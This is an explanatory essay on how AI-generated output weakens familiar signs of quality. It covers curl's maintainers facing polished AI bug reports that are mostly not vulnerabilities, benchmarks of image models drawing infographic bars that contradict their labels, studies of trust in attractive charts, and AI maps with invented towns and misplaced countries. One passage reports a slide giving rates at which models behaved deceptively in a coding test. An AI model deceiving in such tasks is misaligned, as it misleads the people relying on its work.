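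The OSS-Scanner batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers found real problems behind 41 of them but accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Of the other four reports, three did not describe bugs, and one suggested a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. The team had recently raised its threshold for minor vulnerabilities, so the acceptance rate is not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

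A maintainer who trusted these reports would have been right 91% of the time that there was a bug, but 11% of the time that it was a vulnerability. All the reports were long and detailed, so the quality of the writing did not help to show which ones described vulnerabilities. In slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg described such reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong about security".

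This also explains why better reports can take more work to reject. One search was enough to expose the HTTP/3 report, but to decide whether a real bug could hurt anyone, a maintainer has to know how other programs use curl and what its documentation promises. According to Stenberg's slides, an issue takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer. The team can't refuse to read them, because roughly one in seven is a real vulnerability.

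The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to generate and would cost about $36 to assess.

### What the maintainers tried

In May 2025 Stenberg added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. *curl Takes Action Against AI Bug Reports* (2025) says that anyone who answered yes could expect many follow-up questions demanding proof. This gave reporters a good reason to lie, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting to using AI. The question would be useless now even if everyone answered honestly, because everyone would give the same answer.

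The team also banned people who sent AI junk, but those people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better but didn't stop the reports. Many senders seemed to believe they were helping, so they had no reason to think the warnings were about them.

People often suggested charging a submission fee and refunding it for good reports. In principle, someone who had tested a flaw would risk the money more readily than someone who was guessing, so submitting a report would again be some evidence that the flaw was real. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments are a lot of work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

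The effect of ending the bounty is less clear. Stenberg had long suspected that money attracted the junk reports, and they disappeared within a few months. On 4 February he wrote that ending the payments might not make much difference, but by the end of the month the number of reports had fallen substantially. The move to GitHub could have caused some of that fall.

Comparisons with other projects also cast doubt on money as the main cause. According to HackerOne's figures, Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but saw no meaningful increase in reports while curl's rose sharply. Someone at Stenberg's talk said that their project had never paid a bounty and had still seen a 600% increase. Report quality improved across many projects at once in spring 2026, so better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. Ending the bounty may have driven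 off some of the guessers, but it did not reduce the workload for long.

In *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg tells reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, and to open with a short explanation in their own words. He argues that someone who can't write that explanation doesn't understand the problem well enough to report it. A chatbot could write the explanation too, so the reproducer is the stronger safeguard. Anyone can fake debugger output, but maintainers can run a reproducer to check whether it works.

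The worst flaw reported to the curl project in 2026 could cause curl to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, which might let an attacker run their own code. A researcher reported it on 15 September with a complete software environment for reproducing the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. But AI tools can now produce working reproducers for trivial bugs as well, and running one does not show whether the bug matters.

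Curl's maintainers can screen proposed code changes with much less work than vulnerability reports. About 200 automated jobs test each change, and the maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes. They have no such test for whether a bug is dangerous.

With no way to filter the reports, the team has tried to limit its workload. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers got a rest, but by October they were close to their limit again.

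Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that each report still requires as much work, and hopes only to spread that work among more people. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix.

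## Infographics whose numbers and bars do not match the data

A reader can check a bar chart by comparing the height of each bar with the number printed above it. Few readers do, because most people make charts in spreadsheets and plotting programs, which calculate the height from the number. A neatly drawn bar has therefore been a good sign that the bar matches its label, even when the label is wrong. It is a less reliable sign now that AI systems can produce charts without calculating bar heights from the numbers.

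### Plotted charts and painted charts

AI systems make charts in two ways. A language model can write a program that plots a table of data, or a *text-to-image model*, which generates pictures from written descriptions, can produce a picture that looks like a chart.

Suppose the lead in a town's water measured 4 micrograms per litre one year and 12 the next. A plotting program sets each bar's height by multiplying the reading by a fixed scale. At 20 pixels per microgram, the first bar is 80 pixels tall and the second is 240. If someone corrects the 12 to 8 and reruns the program, the second bar shrinks to 160 pixels.

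A text-to-image model has no rule that sets a bar's height from its value. It generates an image from a description, using patterns it learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. It may have learned that larger numbers usually come with taller bars, but nothing forces a bar for 12 to be three times as tall as a bar for 4. The model can print a correct "12" above a bar of the wrong height, leave out a year, or add one that was never in the data.

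Plotting guarantees only that the bars follow the table and the axis, so plotted charts can be wrong too. If the table contains 21 instead of 12, the program prints "21" above a bar of the right height for 21, and nothing in the chart looks odd. The program might also plot the wrong column, or start the axis at 3 instead of zero, which would make the second bar nine times as tall as the first.

*Infogen* (Ghosh, Garimella and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns text into infographics. Three language models each read a document and propose a plan that lists every chart's type, labels, values and position. A fourth picks the best plan, because even the strongest model sometimes invents things. Another model then turns the plan into Python code, and a reviewer model suggests corrections for up to five rounds.

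The most dangerous step is the first, when a model copies numbers out of prose. One of the sample documents reports that in 2014, 94% of Democrats were more liberal than the median Republican, while 92% of Republicans were more conservative than the median Democrat. If the plan swapped the two figures, the code would still draw bars that matched their labels. The reviewer might catch the swap by checking the document, but a reader with only the chart could not.

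### How IGenBench tested image models

In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably text-to-image models generate infographics. They collected 42,315 real infographics, mostly from publishers such as Statista and Visual Capitalist, and chose 600 that covered 30 types, from pie charts to flow diagrams. For each one, a language model described the design and extracted the data, and people corrected the results. The image models received both the description and the data, so their input included the right numbers.

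The researchers then wrote 5,259 yes/no questions, of ten types, about what the finished pictures should contain. Some were based on individual sentences of the description, such as whether the title had the right wording. Others were based on experts' short list of requirements, for example that every data item should appear and that sizes should be proportional to values.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions by looking at the pictures, with instructions to treat anything unclear as a failure. To check its answers, the researchers had people answer the same questions and compared the average scores over 100 random samples of 25 items, which gave a correlation of 0.90. This supports the model's average scores more than its individual answers, and because the samples overlapped, they provide much less evidence than 100 separate tests would.

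The judge was weakest on whether sizes matched values, the type of question that matters most here. It disagreed with people on 12% of these questions, compared with 2.5% of questions about titles. Its errors on sizes were usually missed faults, so the published scores for sizes are probably a little too high. The judge does not seem to have favoured Google's own image models, since judges from two other companies ranked the ten models in almost the same order and gave Google's models slightly higher scores than it did.

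### Good titles and missing data

The best of the ten models, Google's Nano Banana Pro, satisfied 90% of the questions. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 came second with 61% and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 third with 55%. The other seven scored between 10% and 48%. But Nano Banana Pro satisfied every question for only 49% of its infographics, GPT-Image-1.5 for 12% and Seedream 4.5 for 6%. No other model exceeded 2%.

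The table shows the results by question type. The last column, for OpenAI's later GPT-Image-2, comes from *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a technical report on another image model.

| Questions satisfied | Average of the ten models | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data item present, none added | 21% | 84% | 89% |
| Sizes and colours match the data | 26% | 86% | 61% |
| Items in the right order | 27% | 90% | 93% |
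| Bars, points or regions drawn as asked | 35% | 87% | 87% |
| Number labels and notes | 40% | 93% | 94% |
| Axes and scales | 40% | 93% | 98% |
| Legend | 46% | 96% | 95% |
| Type of chart | 49% | 92% | 93% |
| Title and subtitle | 54% | 98% | 99% |
| Decoration | 66% | 94% | 95% |
| **All questions** | **39%** | **90%** | **88%** |
| **Infographics with no failed question** | **7%** | **49%** | **38%** |

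On average, the models did best on decoration and titles, which a viewer takes in at once, and worst on drawing the data completely and correctly. Seedream 4.5 got 95% of titles right but only 34% of the questions about missing or added data.

Tang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between success on one type of question and success on another within each model's output. The correlation was 0.03 between getting the title right and getting the sizes right, and 0.01 between decoration and complete data. Across different models, success on these questions does correlate, because better models are better at nearly everything. A correct title is therefore some evidence that a good model made the infographic, but a viewer who already knows which model made it learns almost nothing about its data from the title.

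The gap between 90% and 49% is mostly a matter of multiplication. Each infographic had 5,259 / 600, or about 8.8, questions. If Nano Banana Pro had a 90% chance of satisfying each one, and a failure on one made failure on the others no more likely, the share of infographics with no failures would be

0.90^8.8 ≈ 0.40.

Nano Banana Pro got 49% of infographics entirely right, more than would be expected if failures were independent, so the failures cluster somewhat in certain infographics. It failed about 0.88 questions per infographic, or about 1.7 per faulty one. Some clustering is to be expected, because prompts with more data were harder. If failures were independent, a model would have to satisfy 99.4% of questions to get 95% of infographics entirely right.

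An infographic can fail a question without showing a false number, because a missing icon or a label that the judge could not read clearly also counts as a failure. An infographic that passed every question may still contain mistakes. The researchers told the model that wrote the data questions not to ask about each row of data, so the questions could miss one wrong value among twenty. The 49% is therefore the share of infographics that passed about nine checks each, and the share with no error of any kind could be lower.

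GPT-Image-1.5's score is also in some doubt. When the researchers tested the models on 100 infographics published after the models' release, most scored about the same as before, but GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 52% of questions to 29%. Its training data may have included some of the original infographics.

### Later models

GPT-Image-2, released in April 2026, is far better than GPT-Image-1.5 but did not overtake Nano Banana Pro on this benchmark. It was ahead on most types of question but well behind on whether sizes and colours match the data. The comparison is rough, because *SenseNova-U1.5* repeats the original figures for Nano Banana Pro and adds new ones for later models, and because judges are least reliable on this type of question. Even so, GPT-Image-2 scored only 61% on it, though it got 99% of titles right. Two other newer models, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0, satisfied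 73% and 74% of all questions and got 17% and 13% of infographics entirely right.

*ChartSync* (Yu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different test, in which 14 image models were asked to edit existing charts. In 235 of the 870 edits, changing a number also required changing a shape, such as widening a pie slice when its value goes from 20% to 35%. A model judged how well each image model changed the text and, for those 235 edits, the shape.

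| Score out of 100 | Text changed correctly | Shape changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 89 | 74 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 62 | 14 |
| Rebuilding the chart in code | 93 | 29 |

The text scores cover all the edits but the shape scores cover only some, so the gap between the columns is approximate. It is still too large to ignore for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the best of the freely available models. This model often replaced a number but left the old slice unchanged, producing a clean chart in which the new label does not match the slice.

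Editing the chart through code also worked badly in this test. The system had only a picture of the chart, so a model had to guess the code behind it before making any changes, and much of the original was lost in the process. Plotting from code keeps shapes tied to the data only when the original data is available.

There is less evidence on the newest models. In *ChartGalaxy++*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven image models detailed specifications of what an infographic should contain and where. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first, but it scored 64.2 out of 100 on preserving the spatial relations between elements, compared with 62.5 for GPT-Image-2. The test measures layout and wording, so it does not show whether the newer model draws bars of the right length.

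### Painting the pictures and plotting the data

The system in *InfoAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods, using an image model for backgrounds and illustrations, and code for text, numbers, charts and arrows. It then checks the result against its plan and repairs any errors it finds. On IGenBench, it satisfied 93% of questions and got 59% of infographics entirely right, up from 45% before repairs.

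In the same experiments, a language model that wrote code for each whole infographic got 32% of them entirely right, compared with 49% for Nano Banana Pro. The lower score doesn't necessarily count against plotting, because IGenBench also tests illustrations and layout, where code has no advantage, and about 4% of the attempts produced no usable picture.

In a more direct test, the researchers changed only how their own system produced text and data graphics. When the image model produced them, the share of infographics that met every critical requirement fell from 61.5% to 38.5%.

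They also compared an image model's infographics with code-drawn ones based on the same evidence. The image model's infographics scored higher on an automatic measure of visual quality (4.5 against 3.9) but lower on accuracy of the required text (83 against 95). Anyone choosing between the two sets by appearance would have picked the less accurate one. The image model, Qwen-Image, was one of the weaker ones on IGenBench, so a better model would probably narrow the accuracy gap. These scores don't measure whether viewers are more likely to believe the better-looking infographics.

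### What a reader would need to notice

One of the IGenBench prompts asked for a chart of the world's most visited websites as of June 2024, with 15 circles sized in proportion to monthly visits. Each circle needed the site's name, its visits in billions, its rank and a small icon, and a legend had to list the U.S., China, Russia and the Czech Republic. Seedream 4.5 and Qwen-Image put sites in the wrong order and garbled some of the text, which a reader might well spot. Nano Banana Pro made less obvious mistakes, drawing 16 circles and giving some of them the wrong colour.

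To notice the extra circle, a reader would have to count the circles and know that there should be 15, but the title requested in the prompt gives no number. A repeated rank might also reveal it to someone who checked every circle. To notice a wrong colour, the reader would have to know which country each website belongs to, which is easy for google.com and harder for a site that is popular in only one country.

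The sizes are even harder to check by eye, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its width. A site with a quarter of Google's 82 billion visits should have a circle half as wide as Google's, and most people would need a ruler to tell whether it does. To check the visits themselves, they would need the original figures. A real Statista infographic normally names its source, which tells readers where to look. The generated copies lacked this because the researchers had told the model that wrote the prompts to leave out data sources and footnotes.

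Checking the name, visits, country and size of 15 circles means 60 checks. At 20 seconds each, they would take 20 minutes, for a picture most people would look at for a few seconds.

Some errors are easier to catch than others. In *BizGenEval*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-Image-1.5 for a chart with five points labelled 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12, and it labelled all of them 12. A careful viewer might find five identical labels suspicious. *InfoAgent* gives the example of an arrow from a correct percentage to the wrong slice of a pie chart. This error would be much harder to spot, because the number, the slice and the arrow would all look normal.

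People also publish charts whose bars don't match the numbers, and can miss the error even when the data is their own. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, one slide compared its models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, the older o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. The 52.8% bar was taller than the 69.1% bar, which was the same height as the 30.8% bar. Viewers soon noticed, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "mega chart screwup".

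The slide is not evidence about image models, since someone using ordinary presentation software can make the same mistake. But it had clean bars and the house style of a leading technology company, and no one who saw it before the broadcast caught the error. Viewers could catch it because there were only a few bars, each with its number printed on it.

Another slide in the same livestream showed how often the models behaved deceptively in a coding test. It listed rates of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, but GPT-5 had the shorter bar. This time the number was wrong. OpenAI's written announcement put GPT-5's rate at 16.5%. Viewers could tell from the slide that the bar and the number disagreed, but they needed the announcement to learn which was wrong.

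## Whether attractive charts and pictures are believed more

A wrong chart does more damage if its looks make people believe it. Researchers have used graphs, photographs and videos to test whether looks affect trust. Looks often raise trust, but usually by a modest amount, and one well-known result about charts has failed to replicate.

### Attractive graphs and the people behind them

Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton (2021) collected 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news publications and 439 from social media. They asked people how beautiful each graph looked and how much they trusted it. According to Notes on Persuasion's *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, people had more trust in the graphs they found beautiful, and this was true of graphs from all three sources.

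That could be because careful people make graphs that are both attractive and accurate. So Lin and Thornton also showed people the same data drawn in more and less attractive ways, and people trusted the attractive versions more. Colour, which has no bearing on whether the data are right, did the most to make a graph beautiful. People preferred vibrant colours and liked black, white and red least.

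People also assumed that the makers of beautiful graphs were more competent. Once Lin and Thornton accounted for this assumption, beauty had no significant further effect on trust. This fits the idea that people trust polish because it takes skill and effort to produce. But perceived competence and trust were only correlated, so people may instead have judged the maker competent because they already trusted the graph.

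In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes*, Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 users of the social media site Tumblr and 240 other Americans about what else they infer about a chart's maker. Each person viewed five charts as if scrolling through a social media feed, with placeholders instead of words so that they had to judge by the design. Ratings of beauty alone explained 12% of the variance in trust, a correlation of about 0.35 (√0.12). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the more attractive of two charts would also be the more trusted one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

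The model explained 51% of the variance once it included whether viewers thought the maker shared their values, was skilled with data, and wanted to inform or persuade. Presumed intent contributed 38% and beauty 13%, though the impressions' contributions overlap. Beauty mattered less when viewers thought the chart was meant to inform them.

The comparison probably overstates how much perceived intent matters to trust, relative to beauty. Saying that a chart was made to persuade you is close to saying that you don't trust it, and the same person gave both ratings in one sitting. Beauty is more distinct from trust, so its weaker correlation is unsurprising.

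Polish can make people trust a chart less. For *Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Tumblr users. Some took very well-designed graphs for advertisements and distrusted them, and thought scientists had made some of the uglier ones. In the later surveys, people called bland charts with default settings "earnest" and "more objective".

McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025), in *Trustworthy by Design*, found a similar split when they asked 40 people to rank charts by trustworthiness and explain their rankings. People generally trusted attractive charts more, but some saw infographics as attempts to sway them. Each person tended to apply consistent criteria, which sometimes contradicted other people's.

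Distrusting slick design offers little protection, because someone who wants to fool a wary viewer can ask an AI for a chart that looks like an office worker made it in a spreadsheet.

### Charts and photographs that prove nothing

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported that people found promotions for fake drugs more convincing with a graph, even a trivial one (Preston, 2014, *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*). According to a 2018 update to that article, other researchers tried to replicate the study and did not get the same result. Dragicevic and Jansen made one such attempt. Journals have also retracted or corrected many of Wansink's papers because of problems with the data, so the original study is poor evidence that trivial charts persuade.

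Unnecessary charts can still persuade people, despite the failed replications. In a crowdsourced study, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) found that showing accurate but superfluous charts alongside a predictive model led people to support highly discriminatory models without good reason. Checking the charts against the data would not have helped, because the charts were correct and people's mistake was to treat them as a reason to trust the model.

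The evidence for photographs is better. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) tested photographs that related to a claim but gave no evidence for or against it. In the first experiment, students saw 80 celebrity names, half of them with a photograph of the celebrity at work, and had three seconds to respond to each. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other judged "This famous person is dead".

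The photographs made people more likely to agree that someone was alive, but also more likely to agree that someone was dead, even though the pictures showed them alive. For example, a picture of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium with a flag shows him alive and suggests that he is a politician.

| Claims judged | Participants | Effect of the added material (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
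| Celebrity alive or dead, New Zealand students | 92 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity alive or dead, Canadian students | 48 | 0.19 |
| Same task, unfamiliar names, photo or written description | 54 | 0.17 |
| Trivia, such as whether macadamias and peaches are related | 70 | 0.09 |

Partial η² is the variation due to the photographs as a share of that variation plus the remaining noise, so 0.09 means 9%. By the usual conventions, these effects range from small to large. They appeared mainly with unfamiliar names and difficult trivia. The photographs had no significant effect when people probably knew the answer, but the difference between easy and hard items was significant in only one of the three experiments that tested it.

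The third experiment suggests that the effect has little to do with visual quality. Instead of the photograph, some students saw a short list of facts, such as the person's sex, hair, occupation and an object like a podium. These lists raised belief about as much as the photographs did. Newman and colleagues suggest that the details help people imagine the claim being true, and that people mistake what they imagine for evidence.

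Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect several times but found that it depends on the setting in which people judge the claims (*Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*). Bogart, Loftus and colleagues found that photographs did not increase "true" responses in an experiment on misinformation and memory (*Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*).

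Unlike a loosely related photograph, a generated image can appear to show the event that a false headline describes. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* reports a preregistered experiment in which people believed false headlines more when the accompanying images looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. It also reports preliminary evidence that paying attention to the images' properties selectively lowered belief in false headlines.

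### Visible faults in video

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a faulty picture makes a message less credible, using a recorded educational video about viruses. Some viewers saw a version with a semi-transparent copy laid over the picture, which drifted ahead of the original and then behind it. Among 333 Americans, the distorted video's average credibility rating was 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2 for the original. Viewers also found it much harder to take in, rating its ease at 57 out of 100, compared with 87 for the original.

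A second experiment with 355 people used a fainter copy, and viewers did not rate it significantly less credible than the clean version. Viewers seem to forgive mild faults. In the first experiment, they rated even the badly distorted video well above the middle of the scale.

The third experiment, with 365 people, replaced the presenter's face, voice or both with synthetic ones. Only replacing both significantly reduced credibility, from 6.18 to 5.64, or about half a standard deviation. This time viewers found the synthetic version about as easy to take in as the recording, so fluency can't explain the drop.

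Suspicion is a more likely explanation. When both face and voice were synthetic, 54% of viewers thought the video was digitally altered, compared with 14% for the untouched recording. Whichever version they watched, viewers who suspected alteration tended to rate the video as less credible (a correlation of −0.40). They may have used visible faults as clues to its origin.

If so, the penalty depends on viewers noticing the faults. The researchers collected their data in 2023, using a method that produced a face only 256 pixels wide. Newer systems leave fewer visible faults, so viewers today would probably penalise synthetic video less.

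### Which improvements experts accept

Some ways of making a picture more attractive also change what it shows. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 visualization specialists and scientists to rate, from 0 to 5, how acceptable 15 alterations to a three-dimensional scene of a teapot would be. Each picture switched back and forth between the original and the altered version, with a label naming the change.

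The experts rated moving the camera (3.38), smoothing (3.27) and changing the lighting (3.19) as the most acceptable changes. They rated leaving out features (1.62), adding them (1.61) and changing an object's shape (1.40) as the least acceptable. They cared more about whether a change affected the meaning than whether it altered the data. Smoothing, which alters the data, scored much higher than camera blur, which doesn't.

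The experts then rated the same pictures again, imagining that an AI system had made the changes. Every rating fell, although the ranking stayed much the same. They commented that they expected a human designer to understand the subject and take responsibility for the result, and worried that an AI system would invent things.

Unlike these experts, an ordinary viewer sees the finished picture without the original or a label, so new lighting and an invented feature can both look like good work. The experts found AI-enhanced pictures more acceptable in social media posts (2.21 on a scale from 0 to 4) than in research papers (0.96), but social media users are less likely than a paper's readers to have the data or expertise to spot an invented feature.

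### Source lines

A line naming the data source can raise trust in a chart more than colour does. In *Subjective visualization experiences*, Koesten, Dimmery and colleagues (2023) showed 86 students eight simple bar charts of made-up weather data, one at a time. The source line raised trust by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Using blue bars instead of grey added 0.1 to 0.2 points, and using vertical bars instead of horizontal added about 0.2.

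The order reversed when another 127 students chose between pairs of charts. Students were 40–50 percentage points more likely to pick a chart if it had vertical bars, and 20–30 points more likely if it was in colour. The source line detectably affected trust only when the two charts were otherwise identical. In interviews with 20 more students, some did not notice the source line. One trusted a vertical chart without a source over a horizontal one with a source because the vertical chart looked "more professional".

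The rating task is more realistic than the paired choices because people usually see charts one at a time. But each student in that task saw charts both with and without a source line, and the contrast may have drawn attention to the line. The half-point difference is therefore probably too high for a chart that someone glances at on a phone. The paired choices are closer to asking an image model for two versions of a chart and picking one to publish.

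People who do notice a chart's source can trust the chart much more if the source is well known. *Visual brokerage* describes a focus group about migration charts in which one participant said that Oxford University "does give a certain authority" and that its data were therefore probably right.

The source in the experiment by Koesten and colleagues was fictitious, so it raised trust without supporting the data. A text-to-image model can just as easily print the name of a real statistics office under an invented chart. The best image models already get nearly every title right, and a source line is also a short piece of text.

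Although a genuine source line helps readers check a chart, an invented one can make a false chart harder to reject. A reader who can't find the cited table has to work out whether it doesn't exist, has moved or would come up under a different search term.

### How strong the heuristic is

The visual quality heuristic is real but fairly weak, and it influences people most when they know little about the subject and have no reason to suspect the maker. Even these modest effects may overstate how much looks change what people believe, because most of the researchers measured trust by asking for a rating. In a study described in *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022), people rated maps for trustworthiness and then chose one for a fire engine to use in an emergency. They did not always choose a map they had rated highly.

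People may also trust a chart's design without trusting its data. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort*. As charts became more complex, trust in the visual design fell, rose, fell and rose again, while trust in the data stayed stable. People who say they trust an attractive chart may therefore mean mainly that it is well made.

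First impressions of a chart can also change once people read its text. In a third survey, Fox and colleagues showed 40 people charts with the text hidden and then with it restored. Many first thought that a colourful grid came from a scientific or educational organisation. After reading that it was about spices and came from a recipe website, people thought its maker was less skilled with data, but trusted the chart more.

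Visible mistakes or an obvious agenda can make readers distrust a chart even when it appears in a professional setting. *From content to context*, an interview study of COVID-19 charts in UK newspapers, found that both undermined trust, while the type of chart made little difference. Polish may therefore make a false chart more believable mainly by removing reasons to reject it.

Design mistakes were already a poor way to spot misleading charts during the pandemic. The Visualization Design Lab (2023) found that only 11% of the misleading COVID-19 posts with charts it studied broke common design rules, for example by cutting off an axis. The rest misled in other ways, such as picking convenient dates or treating a correlation as a cause.

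## Generated maps of Africa, Idaho and elsewhere

To judge a map, a viewer has to compare it with the place it shows or with another map, but most people simply trust it. In *The Mapmaker's Mantra*, Buckley, Carroll and Brown write that people widely regard maps as objective and authoritative. They drafted principles for mapmakers because they hoped to keep maps from losing authority the way news had on social media.

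This trust has a practical basis. Someone who maps vaccination rates across Africa normally opens a file of boundaries that mapping agencies have already drawn up, and puts their own figures on top. Even if the figures are wrong, Nigeria will be on the Gulf of Guinea. So a tidy *base map*, meaning the coastlines, borders and place names underneath the data, has been a good sign of correct geography even when the mapmaker was careless.

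Maps also used to take a long time to make. In *Second Half of the Year Day (182/365)* (2026), Kenneth Field, co-leader of the International Cartographic Association's Commission on Map Design, recalls spending ten weeks and 11 pages of code as a student on one choropleth map, which shades areas according to a value. By the time he was thinking of leaving university teaching, students could make the same map in an hour. Software had made maps quick to produce well before generative AI, but it didn't invent countries, because it read the borders from a file. A text-to-image model draws borders and names as it draws the bars in a chart, without working from coordinates.

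Early AI-generated maps were easy to reject. For *The Ethics of AI-Generated Maps* (2023), Kang, Zhang and Roth made 4,675 maps with DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's image model. Some had strings of letters that only looked like place names. A map of Japan had extra land to the west, and one of Michigan had an extra region to the east. A prompt for a "heat map" produced an image in the glowing colours of lava. By 2026, generated maps looked good enough for two US government agencies to show them to the public.

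### The State Department's map of Africa

In late July 2026 Jeff Graham, the top US health envoy, spoke at the AIDS 2026 conference in Rio de Janeiro about the State Department's new health agreements. Halfway through, a slide showed a map of Africa. According to *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the map put Nigeria in the Sahara with no coast, Mozambique in the Horn of Africa instead of the southeast, and Ivory Coast on the wrong side of the continent.

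The department said a team member had produced the map while hastily changing the slides before the event. Reuters found a hidden watermark in the image indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI said it was looking into the report.

People in the audience noticed the errors and took screenshots. Emily Bass, an AIDS expert, published some of the screenshots on Substack, and they spread on LinkedIn, where a post by Matt Petit of the Atlantic Council got about 40,000 views. Petit wrote that whoever created and approved the slide "did not know where countries in Africa are" and had not cared to check.

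On Thursday 30 July the department acknowledged "an unfortunate error" and took "full responsibility" for the confusion caused to attendees, including its African partners (Oduah, 2026, *US admits error after flawed Africa map shown at AIDS conference*). It could not withdraw the slide the way an agency can delete a post, because the audience had already seen and copied it.

Headlines said that the map had mislabelled every country, but Raw Story's *State Department blames unnamed staffer for 'unfortunate' map at global AIDS conference* (2026) says more precisely that it mislabelled every country it highlighted. Random labelling would have done about as well. Shuffling the names of more than a handful of countries puts one name in the right place on average, with a 37% chance that none will be right.

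Anyone who thought to check this map could have rejected it quickly. Finding Nigeria in an atlas takes a few seconds, and checking all the highlighted countries would probably take a few minutes. Petit blamed ignorance as well as carelessness, but the department's account is consistent with haste alone. Someone who knows where Nigeria is may not look for it on a slide they are finishing in a hurry, especially if they think of the map as a background for the talk.

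### Invented towns in a wind forecast

In January 2026, the US National Weather Service (NWS) office in Missoula, Montana, posted an official wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho, with a map that named several places that don't exist. Mellen reported in *‘Whata Bod’*, an article for the Washington Post, that the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, escaping the larger gusts.

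An NWS spokeswoman said the office had used AI to create the forecast's base map. She described the faulty names as "illegible", although people could read them well enough to look for the towns. The agency deleted the post on Monday, the day the Post asked about it, and published a corrected version. The Saturday wind forecast was of little use by then, though she called the correction quick.

Whoever posted the forecast may have been thinking about the wind rather than the base map, which forecasters don't normally have to check because it is the same every day. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Post that people not trained to check for invented names would not realise they were making a mistake.

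The two government maps had different kinds of errors, which needed different checks. Anyone who read "Orangeotild" slowly might have doubted it, and a search would have shown whether it was a real place, even to someone who knew nothing about Idaho. Nigeria, Mozambique and Ivory Coast are all real countries, so checking their names against a list would have found nothing wrong, and the checker had to know or look up where each one was.

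The error on the Idaho map could also discredit the wind probabilities, though nothing in Mellen's report suggests they were wrong. A reader who has just seen two imaginary towns has little reason to believe the 10%. Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, pointed out that AI weather models are a different technology, so people can't judge their physics from a bad graphic. Wardle feared that the public would distrust both technologies.

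It may not have been the agency's first such map. A forecast from its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, on 25 November had contained misspelled place names and carried the logo of Google's Gemini, though the NWS did not confirm that AI had made it. The agency said it doesn't forbid staff to use AI for public material, but that they don't commonly do so. John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years, said its policy was to label experimental products and that leaving the labels off was probably "just an oversight".

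### Errors that only some viewers can see

Whoever made the State Department's map missed its errors, but people who work in Africa noticed them. The same thing happens with less official maps. In July 2026 a man complained on Bluesky about an insurance company's AI map of Belgium, which put Ghent in Wallonia, showed two cities called Namur and gave the country a Mediterranean coast. Belgians know that Ghent is in Flanders, but a customer in another country might have questioned only the coast.

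Even the ICA Commission on Map Design relied on knowledge of the place to catch an AI's mistake. In its *World Nutella Day (36/365)*, a mapmaker was mapping where shops sell Nutella. He rejected the first version because the AI had left out Australia and New Zealand, which he knew was wrong, and he went to the manufacturer's website for the real list. Had the AI left out two countries he knew less about, he might have published the map.

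*How to spot AI maps*, by a conflict mapper who writes as warmapper, includes a more worrying example, a map of armed groups in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara). The map looks professional, has correct spelling throughout and cites ACLED, a respected database of armed conflicts. But it contains extra countries between Togo and Benin, Mali and Burkina Faso, and Mali and Niger. Benin covers a large part of northwestern Nigeria, and Guinea is in two pieces.

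Anyone who compares the map with Google Maps will see these errors right away, but an error in the data was harder to find. The shaded area for JNIM, a jihadist group, stretched too far east in Niger and not far enough west in Mali. warmapper could see this because he had helped make a map of the same conflict a month earlier. Most readers would need a specialist to spot the error, but might think they didn't need one because of the ACLED credit.

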